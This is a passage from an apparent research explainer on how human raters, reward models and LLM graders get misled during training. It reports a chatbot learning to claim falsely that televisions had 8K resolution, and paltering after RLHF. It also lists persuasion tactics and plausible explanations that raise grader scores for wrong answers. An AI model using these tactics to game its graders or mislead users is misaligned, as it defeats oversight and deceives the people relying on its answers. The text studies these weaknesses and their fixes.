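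In one version, the customer compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, the customer first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the requested resolution. The researchers measured what customers actually gained. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price at which the feature was available divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the feature was available for $400 scored 0.8.

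With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their real gain fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, though none did. With feedback after the outcome, satisfaction and real gain rose together, and the chatbot told the customer that no television met the requirement. A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), examines the language chatbots learn in the same kind of marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but the chatbot also made more unverified claims and more often misled people with statements that were literally true (paltering).

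In Liang's experiment, the evaluator became much harder to exploit once it knew how the purchase had turned out, even though its ability stayed the same. A skilled rater who never learns whether the advice worked might therefore be no harder to exploit than an ordinary customer who does. For example, a person who boils their water and then has it tested for lead would give more useful feedback than a contractor who has read both answers carefully. But the evaluator was a language model, so people might respond differently.

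Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of differing ability. No published study appears to have trained the same model separately on feedback from the public and from experts, then had both groups judge both versions. That experiment would measure carry-over directly. Just as importantly, it would show whether experts have weaknesses of their own that a model could learn from their scores. If training on experts' feedback raised their acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points, low carry-over would offer little protection.

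## What changes when the grader is another model?

Even if expert raters prove hard to mislead, most of the scores a model receives in training come from another model. The skeptical argument compares human raters with the public, so it doesn't cover this grader, which may be easier to mislead than the raters are.

### Two ways to automate the scores

The first way is to use a reward model, which imitates the raters. The second is to use a model grader, which is a general-purpose language model. The developer gives it the question, the answer and a rubric or list of principles, and it returns a verdict. This method requires no human ratings, although people usually write the rubric. Developers can also combine the two by training a reward model on a grader's verdicts.

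Companies rarely publish how much of their training uses each method. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) says that developers increasingly use language models in both roles. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the same of graders that assess images as well as text. Neither paper gives figures.

### How a reward model departs from its raters

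A reward model can turn a weak preference into a strong one. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. A reward model that has learned this preference correctly gives the longer answer a slightly higher score every time. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answer will therefore choose the longer one 100% of the time. Training with a penalty for drifting from the original model strengthens the preference less, because it takes the size of the score gap into account.

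A reward model can also learn a preference that its raters never had. Imagine experts who always choose the correct answer and don't care about length. In their data, the correct answer is the longer one in 65 of every 100 pairs, because a full explanation takes more words. A reward model that can't tell which answer is correct will predict the experts' choices best by always favoring the longer one. Training a language model on this reward then encourages padding, even though padding had no effect on the experts.

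Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such gaps with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They took 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it, so the two versions differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models and three language models acting as graders chose between the versions. For most features, the human verdict was the majority choice of three Prolific workers who had passed the platform's test for AI work. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge.

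The human majority chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, but the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority an average of 39.4% of the time.

The features' average correlation with human choices was slightly negative (−0.12), while their correlation with a reward model's choices was positive (+0.36). On average, then, the reward model reversed the human preference instead of exaggerating it, although the paper describes this as overreliance on features that people care about only weakly.

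The reward models' training data may explain why. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often accompany expert knowledge in ordinary answers. When the researchers isolated jargon, people mostly rejected it, but the reward models still chose it almost half the time. People in the test liked lists about as much as the reward models did.

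The people in this test mostly rejected padding, but the reward models usually rewarded it. The comparison is not exact, because the reward models had learned from other people's judgments. Still, hiring raters who resist a tactic does not guarantee a reward model that resists it.

### What different raters teach a reward model

Raters' tastes affect what a reward model can learn. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find recurring differences between paired answers in seven datasets. They estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length equal. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

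Public voters and recruited annotators often disagreed. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it with Anthropic's early crowdworkers. Arena voters liked an informal tone, but PRISM's annotators, who discussed contentious subjects, strongly disliked it. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Anthropic's crowdworkers, however, preferred that the model deflect unethical requests.

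These results support the second premise and part of the third, since jokes that won a model public approval would lower its ratings from paid annotators. But direct answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets, so the preference for formatting seems to carry over from the public to recruited annotators, though the study did not test subject experts. The estimates are correlations, so a feature that predicts a win may not have caused it.

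A reward model can learn only about features that differ between the answers raters saw. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express varied values, and differed more in content. If no pair in a dataset contains an invented citation, the reward model doesn't learn that raters would reject one.

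Raters' choices can also mislead a reward model. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues think the subject was irrelevant to most of the questions. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

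### Classical persuasion tactics

Model graders learned from much the same kind of public text as the models they grade, so persuasion tactics from that text might work on them. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested seven such tactics on 14 language models. They took problems from six mathematics benchmarks, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and asked the graders to score each solution's correctness from 0 to 5. They then added a short persuasive appeal to the same solutions, which should not have raised the scores because the mathematics was unchanged.

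The table covers the four graders the paper reports on in most detail, each on six benchmarks, which gives 24 tests of each tactic. The last column averages GPT-4o's percentage changes over the six benchmarks.

| Tactic | What the appeal claims | Tests in which scores rose | Average change for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves a fair return | 23 of 24 | +1.6% |
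| Consistency | The grader has approved similar work before | 22 of 24 | +1.7% |
| Identity | The solution fits the grader's commitment to logic | 20 of 24 | About 0 |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 of 24 | −1.0% |
| Flattery | The grader has the expertise to see its merit | 16 of 24 | −1.1% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 of 24 | −4.5% |
| Pity | The writer worked in difficult circumstances | 7 of 24 | −1.8% |

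These appeals would probably have little effect on a contractor comparing two anonymous answers. But claims about past approval and effort raised the scores that the model graders gave, even though the graders could not check them.

But the effects were small. The largest increase in these tests, 8%, came from GPT-3.5 on one benchmark, where the average score rose from 3.88 to 4.19. The counts in the table include even tiny increases. For GPT-4o, scores fell in 28 of the 42 tests, so a model that used these tactics indiscriminately would usually have lost points with this grader.

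Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger graders are not much safer. Llama 3.1 70B inflated scores more often than the 8B version, and GPT-4o did so more often than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Combining two tactics raised one grader's scores by as much as 10.6%. When the same grader compared pairs of solutions, an appeal to consistency raised a solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%, but with only 100 questions this could be chance.

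Telling this grader to ignore attempts at persuasion helped against some tactics and not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make it more susceptible to them, because its reasoning often included the persuasive language.

### Tests on newer graders

All of Hwang's graders are now old models. Cai and colleagues tested 14 graders, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each grader saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Some answers came alone, and others with an explanation or with an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives averages for all 14 graders.

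| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 70.1% | 87.4% |

Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain explanation. A technique based on threats raised acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and one based on dense information raised it by 14.4. The most effective technique varied by grader. Generic text unrelated to the question made graders slightly more likely to reject an answer, so the explanation had to support the particular answer. With these graders, a model would gain little from knowing sales techniques and more from being able to explain any answer plausibly, which it can learn from textbooks and encyclopedias.

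The explanations made graders more lenient toward both correct and wrong answers, and the graders' overall accuracy fell by less than two points. If every answer in training came with an equally plausible explanation, this leniency would inflate scores without favoring any answer. But some explanations would be more plausible than others.

Newer commercial graders were generally harder to mislead. GPT-5.4 accepted 64.6% of wrong answers without an explanation and 72.9% with a plain one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation than without one, although Luna was misled on a second set of images.

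Many of the questions were also too hard for the graders, which answered only about half correctly on their own. On an easier set, where they answered 93.2% correctly, persuasion still raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from about 16% to 23%.

Evidence on whether model graders favor longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no such bias in 21 graders, each with a bias score below 0.011 on a common set of chat questions. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length was one of the features on which model graders differed most from people. Both studies included GPT-4o, so newer models probably don't fully explain the difference, and the choice of test may matter. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found severe ones in most graders, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a strong reward model.

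### Is a grader closer to the public than a contractor is?

If model graders reacted as the public does, the second premise would fail wherever they supply the scores. There is some reason to think they do, because they favor answers that agree with the user, while a human contractor has little reason to be pleased when an answer flatters someone else. In Bharadwaj's test, model graders chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for the human judges.

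In other respects, model graders differ from both groups. Facts and evidence moved the British participants in Hackenburg's political experiments more than other strategies did, but dense information had no special advantage with Cai's graders. Tapwal and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which both people and model graders had weaknesses such as deference to authority. But in the work by Lee and colleagues described earlier, only the model graders penalized expressions of uncertainty.

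Movva's results complicate this contrast between human and model graders. Anthropic's crowdworkers disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, by 14 points, but that category combines hedging with failing to answer. Community Alignment annotators were close to neutral about answers that depended on the user's circumstances. People may accept "the lead probably stays in the water" because it still answers the question, while a model grader marks it down for "probably". A model trained with such a grader could become more confident than its users or human raters wanted.

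No study discussed here had the public, trained contractors and current model graders rate the same answers, so it isn't settled how closely a grader's ratings match those of either group. The existing evidence suggests that graders differ from both and have their own tendencies. This leaves the skeptic's second premise mostly true but removes the main reasons to expect the difference to help. Screening, professional pride and accountability make people more careful, but they affect a grader only to the extent that its training and instructions imitate them.

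The fourth premise is weaker with model graders than with people. A grader can score millions of answers without a tactic losing its effect, so the model in training can exploit a fixed weakness throughout training. The two models may also share much of their pretraining text, in which case the grader may rate as plausible the same explanations that the model in training assigns high probability. But explanations do not appear to need to come from the grader's own developer to be persuasive. When Cai and colleagues replaced explanations from an OpenAI model with explanations from a Google model, graders' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.4 points instead of 12.7.

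### Checking facts and correcting graders

The strongest argument for model graders is that developers can give them better ways to check an answer. A grader with a search tool could look up the water company's advice every time it scored an answer about lead, which a contractor with four minutes might not do. A grader scoring code could run many tests instead of the two or three that Wen's evaluators usually wrote.

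Graders are also becoming more accurate. *Reliability without Validity* measured how well graders agreed with the reference verdicts on a set of difficult comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.309, GPT-5.4 scored 0.606 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875.

Changing the grading procedure can help even without new tools. In Cai's experiments, telling graders to decide conservatively increased their rejection of persuasive wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first increased it by 13%. The effect varied by grader, and the conservative instruction made one slightly worse. Tapwal and colleagues had graders write notes quoting the source text before scoring, and did not let them change the notes afterward. This made the graders' rankings and explanations much less sensitive to irrelevant labels. Free-form reasoning did not help Hwang's grader,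 so the benefit may come from basing the verdict on evidence.

Developers can also retrain a reward model once they have found a bias. For each biased feature, such as jargon or vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues added 500 to 1,000 artificial comparisons in which the answer with that feature always lost. The retrained models favored jargon about 26 percentage points less often and vague answers about 30 points less often, with no clear loss in general performance. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Arena votes that had favored unsafe answers over refusals. Accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Retraining human raters this thoroughly would be far slower, and warning people about particular errors often fails to make them more accurate.

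Correcting a reward model can also create new errors. After Bharadwaj's retraining, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on agreeable answers and from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists, though both increases could be chance. Developers also have to know which bias to correct, whereas feedback training can exploit any feature that raises the score, including one that nobody has identified. Fact-checking helps only with the parts of an answer that a source or a test can settle, such as whether boiling removes lead. It can't show a grader whether a reply to a worried parent is kind or merely flattering.
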